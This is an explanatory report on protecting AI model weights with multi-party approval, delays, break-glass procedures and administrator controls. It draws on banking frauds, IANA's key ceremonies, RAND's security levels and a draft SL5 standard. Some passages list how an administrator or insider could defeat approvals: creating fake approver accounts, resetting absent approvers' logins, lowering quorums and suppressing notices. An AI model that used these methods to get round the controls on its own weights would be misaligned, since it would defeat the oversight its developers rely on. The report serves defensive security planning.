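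A notice about copied weights should go to a device that does not depend on the approval server. The New York Fed says it notifies account holders immediately after each payment and leaves it to them to read the notices. If Bangladesh Bank received these notices through the same SWIFT system, as seems likely, the hackers' malware could have hidden them as well.

Even a perfect record has limited value once the asset is gone. Bybit's stolen cryptocurrency moved across public blockchains where anyone could watch it and nobody could edit the history, yet the company has recovered very little of it. A secure record of access to model weights is most useful if people read it before the weights are copied, which requires a delay before copying can begin.

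### A delay before irreversible actions

The New York Fed paid the four orders to the Philippines between 12:26 and 1:02 p.m. on February 4. That same afternoon, it flagged the other 30 orders as suspicious. According to Bentley, a source close to Bangladesh Bank told Reuters that some of the 30 contained the same false names as the four paid orders, and that the central bank rarely paid individuals. If the Fed had held unusual payments for even a few hours, the staff who examined the 30 orders could have seen all 34 together and would probably have stopped them all.

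A delay would have been less useful to Bangladesh Bank, which took nearly 90 hours to send its first stop requests. If the Fed had waited 24 hours and then paid automatically, the money would have left on Friday night in Dhaka, before the bank understood what had happened. The 30 suspicious orders remained unpaid because the Fed would not proceed without an answer. A request for something as serious as copying complete weights should likewise expire at the end of the delay unless someone outside the approval system has confirmed it.

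People also need the authority to act during a delay. Bangladesh Bank alleges in a lawsuit that RCBC employees became suspicious of the Philippine accounts on Friday and had a hold placed on them, but a senior RCBC official had it lifted about 45 minutes later. RCBC was closed on Monday for a holiday. When its staff read the stop requests at 9:11 a.m. on Tuesday, about $58 million was still in the accounts. The money moved to other accounts between 10:24 and 11:37, and RCBC did not restore the hold until mid-afternoon. If these allegations are accurate, the long weekend kept more than 70% of the stolen money within reach for four days, and it was lost because nobody with the power to freeze it did so in time.

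For weights, this suggests requiring two people to approve a copy but letting any one person cancel it. The storage system would check the signatures and then wait, perhaps for 24 hours, the review period RAND recommends. Meanwhile, it would notify the head of the project, the staff at the receiving data center and the security team. If four people receive the notice and each independently has a 30% chance of recognizing a fraudulent request, there is a 76% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.7⁴). The chance drops to zero if the hackers can suppress the notices, and is much lower if everyone is away. A developer could count only working hours, so the wait for a request made on Friday evening would start on Monday.

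The part of the system that releases the asset must also enforce the delay. Bybit could have told its staff to wait a day after collecting signatures, but the hackers would have ignored the instruction. Rivas and colleagues note that the hackers submitted the signed transaction themselves, because the wallet program accepted valid signatures no matter who submitted them. A delay written into the wallet program would have applied to the hackers too. In the example, the storage system should time the delay, and the approval website should not be able to shorten it.

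If one person can cancel requests, a hacked account or a resentful employee could block all of them. This risk is tolerable for planned copies, because a malicious cancellation delays the developer and leaves a name in the record, while a malicious approval could let someone steal the weights. Delay is harder to justify when a live service has failed and engineers need access to repair it, so the developer also needs a break-glass route.

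Hackers could also avoid the approval process completely. The machines that serve customers already have the weights loaded, so an intruder who controls one of them can try to send the weights out without requesting a copy. Because signatures, displays and waiting periods apply only to requests, the developer has to depend here on controls at the edge of the network, such as RAND's cap on outgoing data.

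## Administrator accounts and emergency access in banks

A dishonest administrator inside an organization can act in other people's names and then alter the records, much as outside hackers did at Bangladesh Bank. Adding approvers doesn't prevent this, because the administrator controls the software that counts their approvals. Banks therefore divide administrators' powers among several people and have someone else review their work. They also keep emergency access for when the usual people are unavailable, which can be as dangerous as the administrator accounts if it is carelessly designed.

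### How one administrator can defeat two approvers

Suppose a developer releases a copy of the weights only if any two of seven approvers agree. A single administrator could get around the rule in several ways:

- Create two new accounts, make both of them approvers, and use them to approve the administrator's own request.
- Reset the logins of two approvers who are on vacation and approve the request in their names.
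- Lower the required number of approvals to zero, or edit the program so that its check always succeeds.
- Read the weight files directly through the operating system, without making a request.

An administrator who can edit the logs can delete evidence of their own actions. Giving approvers their own signing devices makes them harder to impersonate, unless the administrator can register a replacement device in an approver's name.

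If each person has a 1% chance of being corruptible, there is a 0.2% chance that at least two of the seven approvers are. If three administrators can each act alone, the chance that at least one of them is corruptible is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, so nearly all the risk comes from the administrators. Requiring two of the three to agree to each change lowers that 3% to 0.03%. Requiring a third approver while administrators can still act alone would barely reduce the total risk.

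Outside attackers want these accounts for the same reason. Microsoft warns in its guidance on privileged access that attackers who compromise management and security systems can immediately use them against a business's most critical assets. It recommends "just-in-time" access, in which administrators get rights for each task instead of holding them permanently. If an administrator needs the rights for five hours a week, a stolen account has them only 3% of the time. A patient attacker can wait for those hours, so just-in-time access works best when someone else has to approve each grant.

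### Reviewing everything an administrator enters

The OCC's handbook on asset management uses the term "security administrators" for the employees who enter and monitor other employees' access to a bank's systems. The OCC reasons that because these administrators can change access, they can also reach and alter records. It therefore wants procedures to require "timely and independent review of all activity entered by a security administrator". The review covers adding and removing users, assigning them profiles (sets of permissions) and changing what a profile allows. The reviewer works from logs or audit trails that record the date and nature of each action.

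The word "all" matters because many organizations check permissions by reviewing a list of current users every few months. An administrator could create two approver accounts at 2:00, use them at 2:05 and delete them at 2:10, and the list would look normal the next day. A reviewer who reads every log entry would see that two accounts had existed for ten minutes.

The reviewer also needs a record of management's decisions to compare with the log. The OCC expects management to approve the profiles and decide who gets them, so each change in the log should match one of those decisions. Without that record, the reviewer could see that someone had become an approver but not whether management had authorized it.

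The handbook is supervisory guidance and uses the word "should", whereas the joint-custody rule for trust assets is a regulation. Banks still have reason to follow the guidance, because the OCC treats inadequate internal control over these operations as an unsafe and unsound practice. For passwords and other ways of verifying users, the handbook refers banks to further guidance, the *Information Security* booklet of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank supervisors coordinate their examinations.

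Reviewing a change afterward does little to protect model weights, since a thief could add an approver and copy a large part of the file within an hour. The developer could fix this by preventing an added approver from approving anything until 24 hours have passed and an independent reviewer has confirmed the change. The OCC's review would then take place before anyone could use the new account. The same delay should apply to lowering the quorum or registering a new signing device.

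Permission removals should take effect immediately. The OCC wants banks to revoke access promptly when someone leaves or changes jobs, and a dismissed employee could do damage during any delay. An administrator could misuse immediate removal to shut out honest approvers, but this would mostly cause delays, because two dishonest approvers in a pool of seven already have a quorum and gain no votes when the other five are removed. Those five might have objected, though, so the security team should receive an alarm when the pool shrinks unexpectedly.

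### SWIFT's rules on privileged accounts

SWIFT sets out its security rules for banks in its Customer Security Controls Framework. The 2026 edition has 26 mandatory controls and 6 advisory ones, according to Deloitte. Control 1.2 covers administrator accounts, and control 5.1 covers separation of duties.

Control 1.2 of the 2025 SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework states, "Access to administrator-level operating system accounts is restricted to the maximum extent possible." Staff may use these accounts only for work such as software installation, maintenance and emergencies, and must otherwise use an account with the least privilege. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework 2025* (2026) reproduces this wording.

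The compliance service SECURITM has published the accompanying guidelines from the 2022 edition, which list the deletion of logs and forensic evidence as a risk. They tell banks to give each administrator an individual account, so the log shows who did what. Nobody may log in with the built-in administrator account, which has no particular owner, except in an emergency or for a task that specifically needs it.

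Control 5.1 requires accounts to follow the principles of "need-to-know access, least privilege, and separation of duties". The 2022 guidelines, also published by SECURITM, list roles that one individual may not combine:

- submitting a transaction and approving it
- administering the application and serving as its security officer
- administering the network and administering the operating system.

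IBM's *Logical access control*, which restates the control for users of IBM's software, adds that the person who designs a database should not also edit its data.

The guidelines then cover administrators: "Sensitive permissions are separated to prevent by-passing the Four-Eyes principle." The rule covers, among other things, the access and security settings of the messaging software and the hardware security modules. SWIFT thus expects banks to prevent any one person from switching off the rule that two people must approve a payment. This is probably the most useful sentence in the framework for a developer to adopt.

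SWIFT requires banks to review accounts at least once a year, which is less often than the OCC requires. An administrator could create and delete a false approver hundreds of times between reviews.

Both controls are mandatory in the 2026 edition, according to *Swift Customer Security Programme (CSP)*, a guide from the payments company Bottomline. Control 1.2 is advisory, however, for organizations that enter all their payments by hand and have no automated connection to SWIFT. The new edition adds guidance on break-glass accounts and lists the "left" and "right" security officers, a pair of administrator accounts in SWIFT's Alliance software, as privileged accounts.

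Only the control itself is mandatory. SWIFT describes its implementation guidelines, which include the list of incompatible roles and the emergency procedure, as common methods and warns against using them as an "audit checklist". A bank may meet the control in another way if it can justify this to its assessor.

SWIFT enforces its security controls mostly by exposing users that fall short. Every user must report its compliance between July and December each year, and an independent assessor, who may be an internal auditor, must support the report. BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026* explains that if a bank admits to falling short, SWIFT shows the bank's status to its counterparties and informs its supervisor, but does not disconnect it. SWIFT's *Understand Controls* says that new controls start as advisory and that users get up to 18 months to prepare. AI developers have no equivalent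 network of counterparties that check on one another, although companies that rent them data centers could ask for similar reports.

### A second person at the keyboard

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, has gone further with a principle it calls "never alone". BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, describes the principle as requiring two people to be present when someone carries out a privileged action, to make sure that the action follows policy. It appears in MAS's guidelines on technology risk, which MAS last revised thoroughly in 2021. The guidelines are not law, and according to a summary on JD Supra, they expand on the mandatory requirements in a separate MAS notice without replacing them.

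Under a "never alone" rule, a second person is present and can interrupt a theft that a reviewer would only read about later. But the observer has to understand the commands, and watching someone type for hours is tedious. The rule therefore suits rare and powerful operations, such as replacing the approval software or changing the master key, better than daily maintenance.

Dividing administrators by system is easier to sustain. The Cloud Controls Matrix, a security standard for cloud services, calls for separate administrative access to data, encryption, key management and logging (csf.tools, *IAM-09*). An administrator who can copy encrypted weights then cannot obtain the key, and neither that person nor the key's administrator can erase the log. However, one company-wide login system often controls access to all four. Whoever administers that system can gain any other administrator's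 access, so it needs the strictest control.

### A break-glass procedure, step by step

Suppose a faulty setting stops a developer's machines from loading a model's weights at 3 a.m., and customers lose service. The repair needs administrator rights that two approvers must normally grant, but only one answers the phone. SWIFT's guidelines call for a documented emergency procedure for when "authorised people are unavailable due to unexpected circumstances".

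The developer sets up an emergency account in advance and uses it for nothing else, so any login is unusual. It stores the password in a sealed envelope in a safe, or in an electronic vault. SWIFT's guidelines require physical protection for written administrator passwords, and the 2026 edition also recognizes a backup hardware security module as a place to keep them. The vault must not depend on the systems the account is meant to repair. If staff need the company network to retrieve the password, they can't get it when that network is down.

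The developer also has to decide what the account can do. The engineer in this example needs to correct a setting and restart the machines, and has no reason to copy the weights. An emergency account can therefore have broad powers to repair the service but none to export the model or raise the cap on outgoing data. This limit matters more than any later step because it still protects the weights if the wrong person opens the envelope.

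Emergency access should still require two people. A design published by Aurelius and Vitruvius (2026) for the Open Security Architecture project keeps dual authorization for break-glass access, along with a full audit trail and automatic expiry, but changes who can authorize it. Much of the need for emergency access arises because no one is paid to be on call at night. If five daytime approvers each have a 30% chance of answering at 3 a.m., there is a 53% chance that fewer than two will answer. If the developer pays three people to be on call at night, and each answers 95% of the time, that chance falls to 0.7%.

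The people on call have to judge whether an emergency is real. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026) warns that a request to reset a password or temporarily disable a second login step may come from an attacker posing as a colleague. Staff should think critically before acting on unusual requests and have a way to report demands for immediate action, pressure for secrecy and attempts to bypass normal procedures. Real emergencies also produce urgent requests, so urgency alone is weak evidence of an attack. The on-call staff can check whether the service is down and call the engineer back on a known number. Neither check is conclusive, since an attacker could cause the outage and then offer to repair it.

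Opening the envelope or vault should automatically set off an immediate alarm. The alarm should reach the security team and at least one person outside the group that can authorize access, through a channel that the emergency account cannot switch off. If the alarm goes only to a shared mailbox that staff don't read until Monday, a thief could use the account all weekend without being noticed.

While the account is open, the system records every command and sends the record to a separate machine. SWIFT requires logs detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct what administrators did. The second authorizer can also watch the session live and end it, which applies the "never alone" principle when it is most useful.

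Emergency access should expire automatically, perhaps after two hours, and any extension should require a new authorization. Staff who have just repaired an outage at 5 a.m. are tired and likely to forget to close the account. At Citigroup, staff loosened a control during the market turmoil of March 2020, and it stayed loose for more than two years because nobody reviewed it.

The developer then replaces the password. SWIFT's guidelines call for a new one after emergency use, and IBM's version requires the change immediately. This stops the engineer from using the old password again, but it doesn't undo other changes made during the session. Someone with administrator rights could have created a second account or scheduled a program to run a week later. The developer should compare the system's accounts, permissions and software with a copy from before the emergency and account for every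 difference.

Finally, someone who did not take part reviews the session, ideally the next working day. The reviewer compares the recording with the outage to check whether the repair needed each command, and should also find out why the normal approvers were unavailable. If staff use the emergency account once a year, the procedure is probably working. Weekly use means they are choosing it over normal access because it is convenient, and people will soon ignore alarms that go off every week.

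Banks seldom publish incidents in which people abuse emergency accounts, so it is hard to know how often this happens. The case for these steps rests on reasoning about what could go wrong and on related failures, such as Citigroup's forgotten exception. There is little direct evidence about which steps matter most.

### The safe that would not open

Strict custody can also lock out authorized people, as happened in February 2020 to the organization that looks after one of the internet's most important keys.

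The domain name system translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since 2010, a master key has signed the top level of this system, the root zone, so computers can check that its entries are genuine. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the nonprofit ICANN, keeps the key in hardware security modules at two sites, in California and Virginia. About every three months, it holds a public ceremony at one of the sites to use the key.

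Activating a module takes three of seven smart cards. The cards stay on site in deposit boxes inside a safe, and a different volunteer from the internet community holds the key to each box. The modules are in a second safe. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the volunteers to come from separate organizations with no affiliation to ICANN or to Verisign, which operates the root zone's other signing key. This independence requirement is stricter than the payment card industry's rule about managers. According to a mailing-list exchange in Kisteleki's *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020), each deposit box also needs a second key, so a volunteer cannot open it alone.

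The policy sets the PIN of every smart card to 11223344 and publishes it. Protection comes from the safes, the boxes and the number of people involved, and publishing the PIN removes the risk that someone forgets it.

On February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, staff were replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was discontinuing the old model. They replaced the first lock without trouble, but the old lock on the second safe, which contained one of the key devices, then failed and would not open. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced the delay and said that the key was secure and that internet users would notice nothing.

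Replacing a safe's lock requires opening the safe, so maintenance is a form of access. After a reader of Schneier's (2020) post *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* asked whether it was a weakness that staff could get into the safes the day before, Kim Davies, who runs IANA's services, replied in a comment that community representatives had been present for the work.

APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the volunteers, explains that the safe's manufacturer prescribes drilling for such failures and supplies instructions. A certified locksmith began the repair on Friday and expected it to take a few hours, but it took two days. On Saturday afternoon, Davies's *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020) reported that the safe was open and workers were installing a new lock. The ceremony began at 5 p.m. that day, three days late, according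 to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020).

Drilling the safe restored access to the equipment without weakening the quorum. IANA still needed three volunteers with their keys, and found three who could stay several extra days. With only two, it would have had to reconvene later or move the ceremony to Virginia. An emergency route that bypasses one broken barrier and leaves the others in place is much safer than one that bypasses them all. Drilling is also noisy, slow and destructive, so nobody could have done it secretly and then restored the safe.

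The delay did little harm because the ceremony was to produce signatures for April through June, and IANA had seven weeks before it needed them. A developer can allow similar time for access to archived models, but not when a service is down at 3 a.m.

Two months later, the pandemic kept the volunteers at home. IANA considered drilling out three deposit boxes to reach the cards but decided against it after the trouble with the safe, according to The Register (2020). Instead, four volunteers sent in their deposit-box keys, and staff were to act for them at the ceremony on April 23, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). Staff planned to make nine months of signatures instead of three because nobody knew when the volunteers could travel again.

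This was a larger concession than the drilling, because employees of one organization would have everything they needed to use the key. But any of the volunteers could have refused to send a key. IANA had also changed its written policy on April 7 to allow signatures to be made further ahead. Current policy requires the executives of both key operators to approve this. Signing further ahead reduces the need for another emergency ceremony, but IANA has to keep the extra signatures safe until they are needed.

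IANA also prepares for the loss of the modules. Seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and any five of them can rebuild it. Assembling five quickly is hard. If each has a 70% chance of being reachable, at least five will be available only 65% of the time. A high quorum makes sense for a procedure that should almost never be needed and can wait a few weeks. Once a year, each shareholder must prove that they still have their share, which takes little effort and reveals a lost share before it is needed.

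### Whether to have an emergency route

The simplest argument against an emergency route is that it permanently gives attackers another way in. The emergency account is powerful, rarely used and designed to work when the usual people are absent. If any one of three people can open it alone, it adds the same 3% risk as three unchecked administrators, and the quorum of two approvers then provides little protection.

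The counterargument is that people will still need emergency access if the official route is removed. At Punjab National Bank, a senior executive described employees sharing passwords when branches were busy. Engineers who expect to be locked out at night may likewise keep a spare login, or leave a session open on a machine that nobody monitors. The security team does not know about these unofficial routes, which have no alarm or expiry date.

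A rough calculation suggests that how the emergency route works matters more than whether it exists. If having no route would cause one extra six-hour outage a year, at $2 million an hour, the route saves $12 million a year. The calculation also assumes that every corruptible person would steal the weights, which overstates the risk. A route that any one of three people can open adds about 3 percentage points to the annual chance of theft, so it pays for itself only if a theft would cost less than about $400 million. If two of the three must act together, the route adds only 0.03 percentage points and pays for itself if a theft would cost less than about $40 billion.

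These figures assume that each of the three people would have to be corrupted independently, and they count only the developer's costs. Much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on other people, which is a reason to be stricter than the developer's costs alone would justify. The figures also assume that the emergency account can reach the weights. Limiting it to repairing the service would remove most of the risk and keep most of the benefit.

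Exporting a complete model probably needs no emergency procedure. A developer that might have to move its service after a fire or flood can place an encrypted copy at a second site in advance, under normal approval, as IANA does with its key. An urgent request for a new copy would then be suspicious in itself.

The hardest case is a lost decryption key for an archived model. A recovery route gives thieves another target, so RAND's SL5 rules out key recovery. Without a recovery route, the developer could lose the model permanently if enough custodians lost their shares of the key. But a developer can train a replacement for a lost model, while it can never retrieve stolen weights. RAND's figures for earlier models put the cost of training in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. For an old model with little commercial value, accepting the risk of loss is reasonable. For a model the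 company depends on, a recovery quorum like IANA's, with custodians outside the company and a yearly check, seems better unless the developer is trying to keep out the most capable states.

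## RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

RAND's rule against key recovery is part of a 2024 set of recommendations that become stricter as the expected attacker becomes more capable. In 2026, a group of security engineers published a draft standard for the strictest level, SL5. Both documents are more specific about weight access than any banking rule, but they leave gaps, especially on what makes approvers independent and how to keep them from approving requests without reading them.

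### Five levels for five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its report. Fourteen held senior posts at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six security specialists from government, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers, and two experts on insider threats. RAND notes that not every expert supported every recommendation. It describes the levels as benchmarks to inform a security team's decisions, not as a certification standard.

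Each level describes the protection needed against one class of attacker, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit of their resources | Main rule on people acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | None |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Two approvals for sensitive code, several for each full copy |
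| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | No individual or pair reaches the hardware without further approval |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Nobody works with the system alone |

The two lowest levels include rules that multi-party authorization depends on. SL1 bans sharing accounts and passwords, the practice that made two approvals worthless at Punjab National Bank. SL2 requires a log that accepts new entries but no edits. Neither level is meant to stop insiders, so neither requires a second person's approval.

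RAND's estimates of how well bribery works help explain why approvals start at SL3. RAND generally placed each defense at the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance of using the method it counters. It scored 38 attack methods from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. Bribery and extortion both score 1 for amateurs and opportunists (at most a 20% chance of success), 4 for crime syndicates and standard state operations (60% to 80%), and 5 for top-priority state operations (more than 80%).

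These scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed more about human intelligence operations than about hacking. They are for a victim with only SL1 security, and they count an attack as successful if it directly helps with a theft, even if the thief needs other methods to complete it. A developer that already requires two approvals should therefore be safer than the scores suggest, though RAND doesn't estimate by how much.

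RAND also points out that recruiters don't have to reveal who they work for. A foreign agent can tell an employee who wants more openness that the files are for a transparency campaign, or tell an employee who fears AI that the theft will slow AI development. Two approvers who share a conviction could fall for the same story even if they work in different departments.

### What SL3 requires

SL3 limits how many people may have each kind of access. At most 100 people may run arbitrary code on the weights under an output cap, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Everyone has to renew their permissions periodically. Outside services get no access to the weights.

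The number of people with access matters even when each person's output is capped. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte a month. If a model occupies one terabyte at 16 bits per weight, a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight would occupy 250 gigabytes. RAND warns that a quarter of the compressed copy, or 62.5 gigabytes, might be enough for dangerous capabilities. One researcher would need more than five years to take out that much, but hackers who controlled 100 researchers' accounts could do it in 19 days.

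RAND's example of a 1% yearly cap on total output would limit all users combined to 10 gigabytes a year from this model. That is less than the 12 gigabytes a year allowed by the example monthly quota for a single researcher, so the two limits are inconsistent for a model of this size. The shared limit is safer because recruiting more researchers or hacking more accounts doesn't raise it.

RAND's detailed text requires multi-party authorization in fewer cases than its summary table suggests. The table lists it among the protections for sensitive interactions in general, including access to the weights. In the detailed text, RAND requires more than one approver only for updates to sensitive code and for full copies of the weights. It doesn't specify two approvers for admitting an engineer to the isolated network or for each session there.

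A developer could follow the detailed text and let one manager admit people to the isolated network. Another SL3 rule partly guards against this by requiring security staff to review every sensitive action beforehand. RAND doesn't say how many reviewers are needed or whether they may work for the same manager as the requester. The code rule similarly doesn't specify whether the author of a change may count as one of the two approvers. The stricter reading of the summary table is better, because an engineer with direct access to the weights can do at least as much damage as one who edits the interface.

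### What SL4 and SL5 add

At SL4, guards and electronic systems must prevent any one or two people from physically reaching the machines that hold the weights without further approval or validation. Two corrupt employees would therefore also have to deceive or recruit whoever gives that approval. This is stricter than the joint-custody rule for a bank's trust assets, which two custodians acting together can satisfy.

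SL4 also requires a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the interface code and putting it into effect. RAND gives the example of an attacker who uses access to several employees' devices to propose and approve a malicious change overnight. The delay gives other staff a chance to see and block the change. RAND labels this measure a "software limitation", although it warns elsewhere that SL4 systems should no longer trust software at critical points. An administrator who could alter the review software might be able to shorten the delay.

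RAND's approach uses hardware to protect the logs. For example, a developer can send them to an otherwise isolated network through data diodes, which physically carry data in only one direction. An intruder on the monitored system could send false entries but could not edit entries already recorded.

People with direct access also undergo closer scrutiny at SL4. RAND recommends a program equivalent to the one the US Department of Defense uses to judge the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons, with some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. The security team can veto decisions about products and working arrangements that might weaken security. Employees also need instructions for reporting illegitimate access outside the company, for instance to the FBI if a senior official is involved. Otherwise, an approver who suspects their own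 boss would have no safe way to report it.

At SL5, authorized staff may interact with the system only when other trusted, authorized people are present. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, including paper documents, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month. If a custodian loses a password or security key, whatever it protects is lost forever. Security policy takes precedence over keeping the service running, so staff may not, for example, connect an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose a fault, even if the service is down.

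RAND's preferred long-term design for SL5 would make approvals less important by using specialized versions of the hardware security module (HSM) that banks use for payment keys, large enough to hold a complete model. Such a device would run or fine-tune the model but have no function for releasing its weights, so even a full quorum of corrupt custodians could not use it to export them. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and judged SL5 unachievable at the time.

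### How many people need access

RAND's experts disagreed sharply over how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless developers cut the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. SL3's limits for three groups look like a compromise. The limit of 20 people for copying the weights fits the stricter view, but up to 170 people could have some form of access if the groups do not overlap.

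RAND's bribery scores can show why the strict camp worries about how many people can make copies. Suppose a state's operation has a 70% chance of recruiting at least one of the 20 people who can, and that each is equally and independently likely to agree. Each person's chance of agreeing is then about 5.8%. If any two of them could make a copy by approving each other's requests, the operation would have a 33% chance of recruiting at least two. With the same individual chance, that probability would be 3% for a pool of five people and 98% for a pool of 100.

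These figures are too pessimistic for a well-run developer. RAND assumed weak security in its scores, and someone might report the recruiter long before the hundredth approach. RAND's requirement that a key executive approve each copy would also stop many pairs.

The other camp's argument is strongest for researchers who use restricted interfaces. Someone who can run experiments but can remove only a few gigabytes a year is much less useful to a thief than someone who can order a copy. RAND similarly says that better interfaces can ease the conflict between security and productivity. But the experts disagreed about output limits too. Some considered them a very useful defense that barely hinders legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to that work.

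A developer can accept much of both positions by counting people separately for each power. It can allow a fairly large number of researchers to work behind a reliable output cap while keeping the group that can copy weights very small. RAND's limits don't cover the people who can approve changes to the interface code or those who administer the servers. These two groups matter as much as the people who can copy weights, because a few of their members acting together could remove the restrictions on everyone else.

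### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be prepared well enough to do so within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of its standard, version 0.1, dated March 2026. A web edition updated in June (SL5 Task Force, 2026) has the same version number, and both editions contain 43 controls.

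The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chips and staff vetting. It supplements a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Later versions will add more, so a rule may be missing only because the task force has not addressed it yet.

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work, though the acknowledgments don't imply that they endorse all of it. The task force and RAND both thank Vijay Bolina, Jason Clinton and Phil Venables, so the two documents are not fully independent where they agree.

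Thiergart and colleagues assume an AI company that uses its best models mainly for its own research, perhaps with the models automating much of it. The company works on a network with no outside connections. Within it, "weight enclaves" contain the machines that use the most sensitive models, and each enclave must fit inside a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Anyone moving a full model to another site must carry it on an encrypted storage device.

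This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty of protecting weights that are in constant public use. It also makes copying a model more like moving share certificates out of a vault, because someone has to carry the copy on a physical device. The draft calls for appropriate safeguards in transit but doesn't say how many people should accompany the device.

The main control on approvals is dual authorization, NIST's version of dual control. Developers decide which actions need it, with emphasis on operations involving protected models or the keys to them. At least one of the two people approving a weight operation must be a custodian from the highest of five staff sensitivity levels. Developers can enforce the rule with an approval system or by splitting a key among several people.

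Under a separate control on physical access, only staff with the highest clearance may enter the protected zones unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including staff one clearance level below, needs a constant escort, and the developer logs everything they do. Entrances have two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person entering with the first, partly to stop staff from sharing credentials.

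The sensitivity levels range from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Staff at every level complete a background disclosure modeled on the form that US government employees submit for a security clearance. At the two highest levels, investigators also interview candidates and their references. Obligations increase with each level. Staff at the third must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must also give notice of travel, and custodians at the fifth accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. A separate framework document contains the detailed definitions and procedures.

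### Where the draft departs from RAND

The draft follows RAND's general approach but differs on several points that affect approvals.

| Subject | RAND's SL5, including lower levels | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | A pair needs further approval to reach the hardware, and nobody works alone | Two authorized people must be present |
| Number of people | Limits of 100, 50 and 20, depending on the access | No numerical limit |
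| Rescreening of people with weight access | Every six months | Every 13 months at the highest level, with intensive monitoring in between |
| Data leaving the isolated network | At most 50 gigabytes a month | Each developer sets a limit for its enclaves |
| Lost keys | No recovery | No rule yet |
| Restoring service | Never by breaking security policy | No rule yet |

The draft's physical rule is weaker than RAND's because two corrupt custodians could satisfy it by themselves. Under RAND's SL4 rule on pairs, which carries over to SL5, they would first have to get past someone else. The draft's remote alarms and guards might serve the same purpose, but a developer that wants RAND's level of protection should explicitly require approval from outside the room.

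The lack of a numerical limit could also cause trouble. Thiergart and colleagues describe the highest sensitivity level as one for weight custodians, but they also put every workstation on the company's secure network inside the protected zones. Read literally, these rules require anyone who does research on that network to have either the highest clearance or an escort who has it. A company with several hundred researchers would probably find constant escorts unworkable and clear most of them at the highest level. Far more people could then serve as custodians than the low tens that RAND's stricter experts wanted.

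The draft is also stricter than RAND in banning interactive programming inside the weight enclaves. At RAND's SL3, engineers on an isolated network may run any code on the weights, and RAND expects some research to continue on such a network at SL5. Under the draft, staff must test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs in the enclaves. Freer experiments take place elsewhere on the secure network, without direct access to the weights.

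### Independent machines but not independent people

The payment card industry prohibits key custodians who form a quorum from reporting to the same person. Neither RAND nor the draft standard has an equivalent rule. RAND gives the chief information security officer as an example of an executive who approves full copies of the weights. A developer needs such a rule because, if the other approvers are on that officer's team, all three approvals come from one chain of command.

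The draft is much clearer about the independence of equipment. Wherever data passes between two sites, the draft requires two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers, so that one flaw does not expose the data. RAND similarly requires independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A developer could apply the same reasoning to approvers by asking whether the second approver would still refuse if an attacker controlled the first approver's manager, laptop and login system.

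The draft relies heavily on vetting, but a single flaw in vetting can compromise several custodians. RAND estimates that a top-priority state operation has a better than 80% chance of placing its own agent in a company, again assuming SL1 security. If a trained agent can pass the developer's interviews and background checks, a second agent with similar preparation may pass them too. Requiring two custodians vetted the same way then provides less protection than it appears to. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies may be unable to vet people well enough against such an opponent, and they leave open whether governments will have to help.

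NIST's commentary on dual authorization, which the draft reproduces, suggests rotating the duty among staff to reduce collusion. But if those staff share a manager, the manager can still influence all of them.

SL5 also calls for bodyguards and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material. These measures address threats against employees and their families, which organizational structure cannot prevent. Protecting each person is expensive, which is another reason to keep the number of custodians small.

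Certification raises the same issue of independence. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or a site security manager certifies that its facilities comply. The task force lists whether this provides meaningful assurance as an open question. A security chief who certifies their own department's work would not meet SWIFT's requirement for an independent assessor.

### Administrators and the power to sign code

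At SL3, RAND's main protection against administrators is the rule that nobody may bypass the approvals on security-related code. RAND also recommends keeping a read-only reference copy of all software that protects the weights and frequently comparing it with the software in use. If an administrator altered the approval program to accept every request, the comparison should reveal the change. The comparison would fail if the same administrator could replace the reference copy, so someone else has to control that copy.

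The draft standard aims to prevent ordinary administrators from accessing the weights. Models run on specialized chips attached to a host computer, which normally has extensive access to the chips' memory. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that decrypt the weights internally and block the host from reading them, even when the command comes from someone with full administrator rights. The chips would also run only programs with a valid signature. This would protect the weights far better than asking an administrator's colleagues to review the logs.

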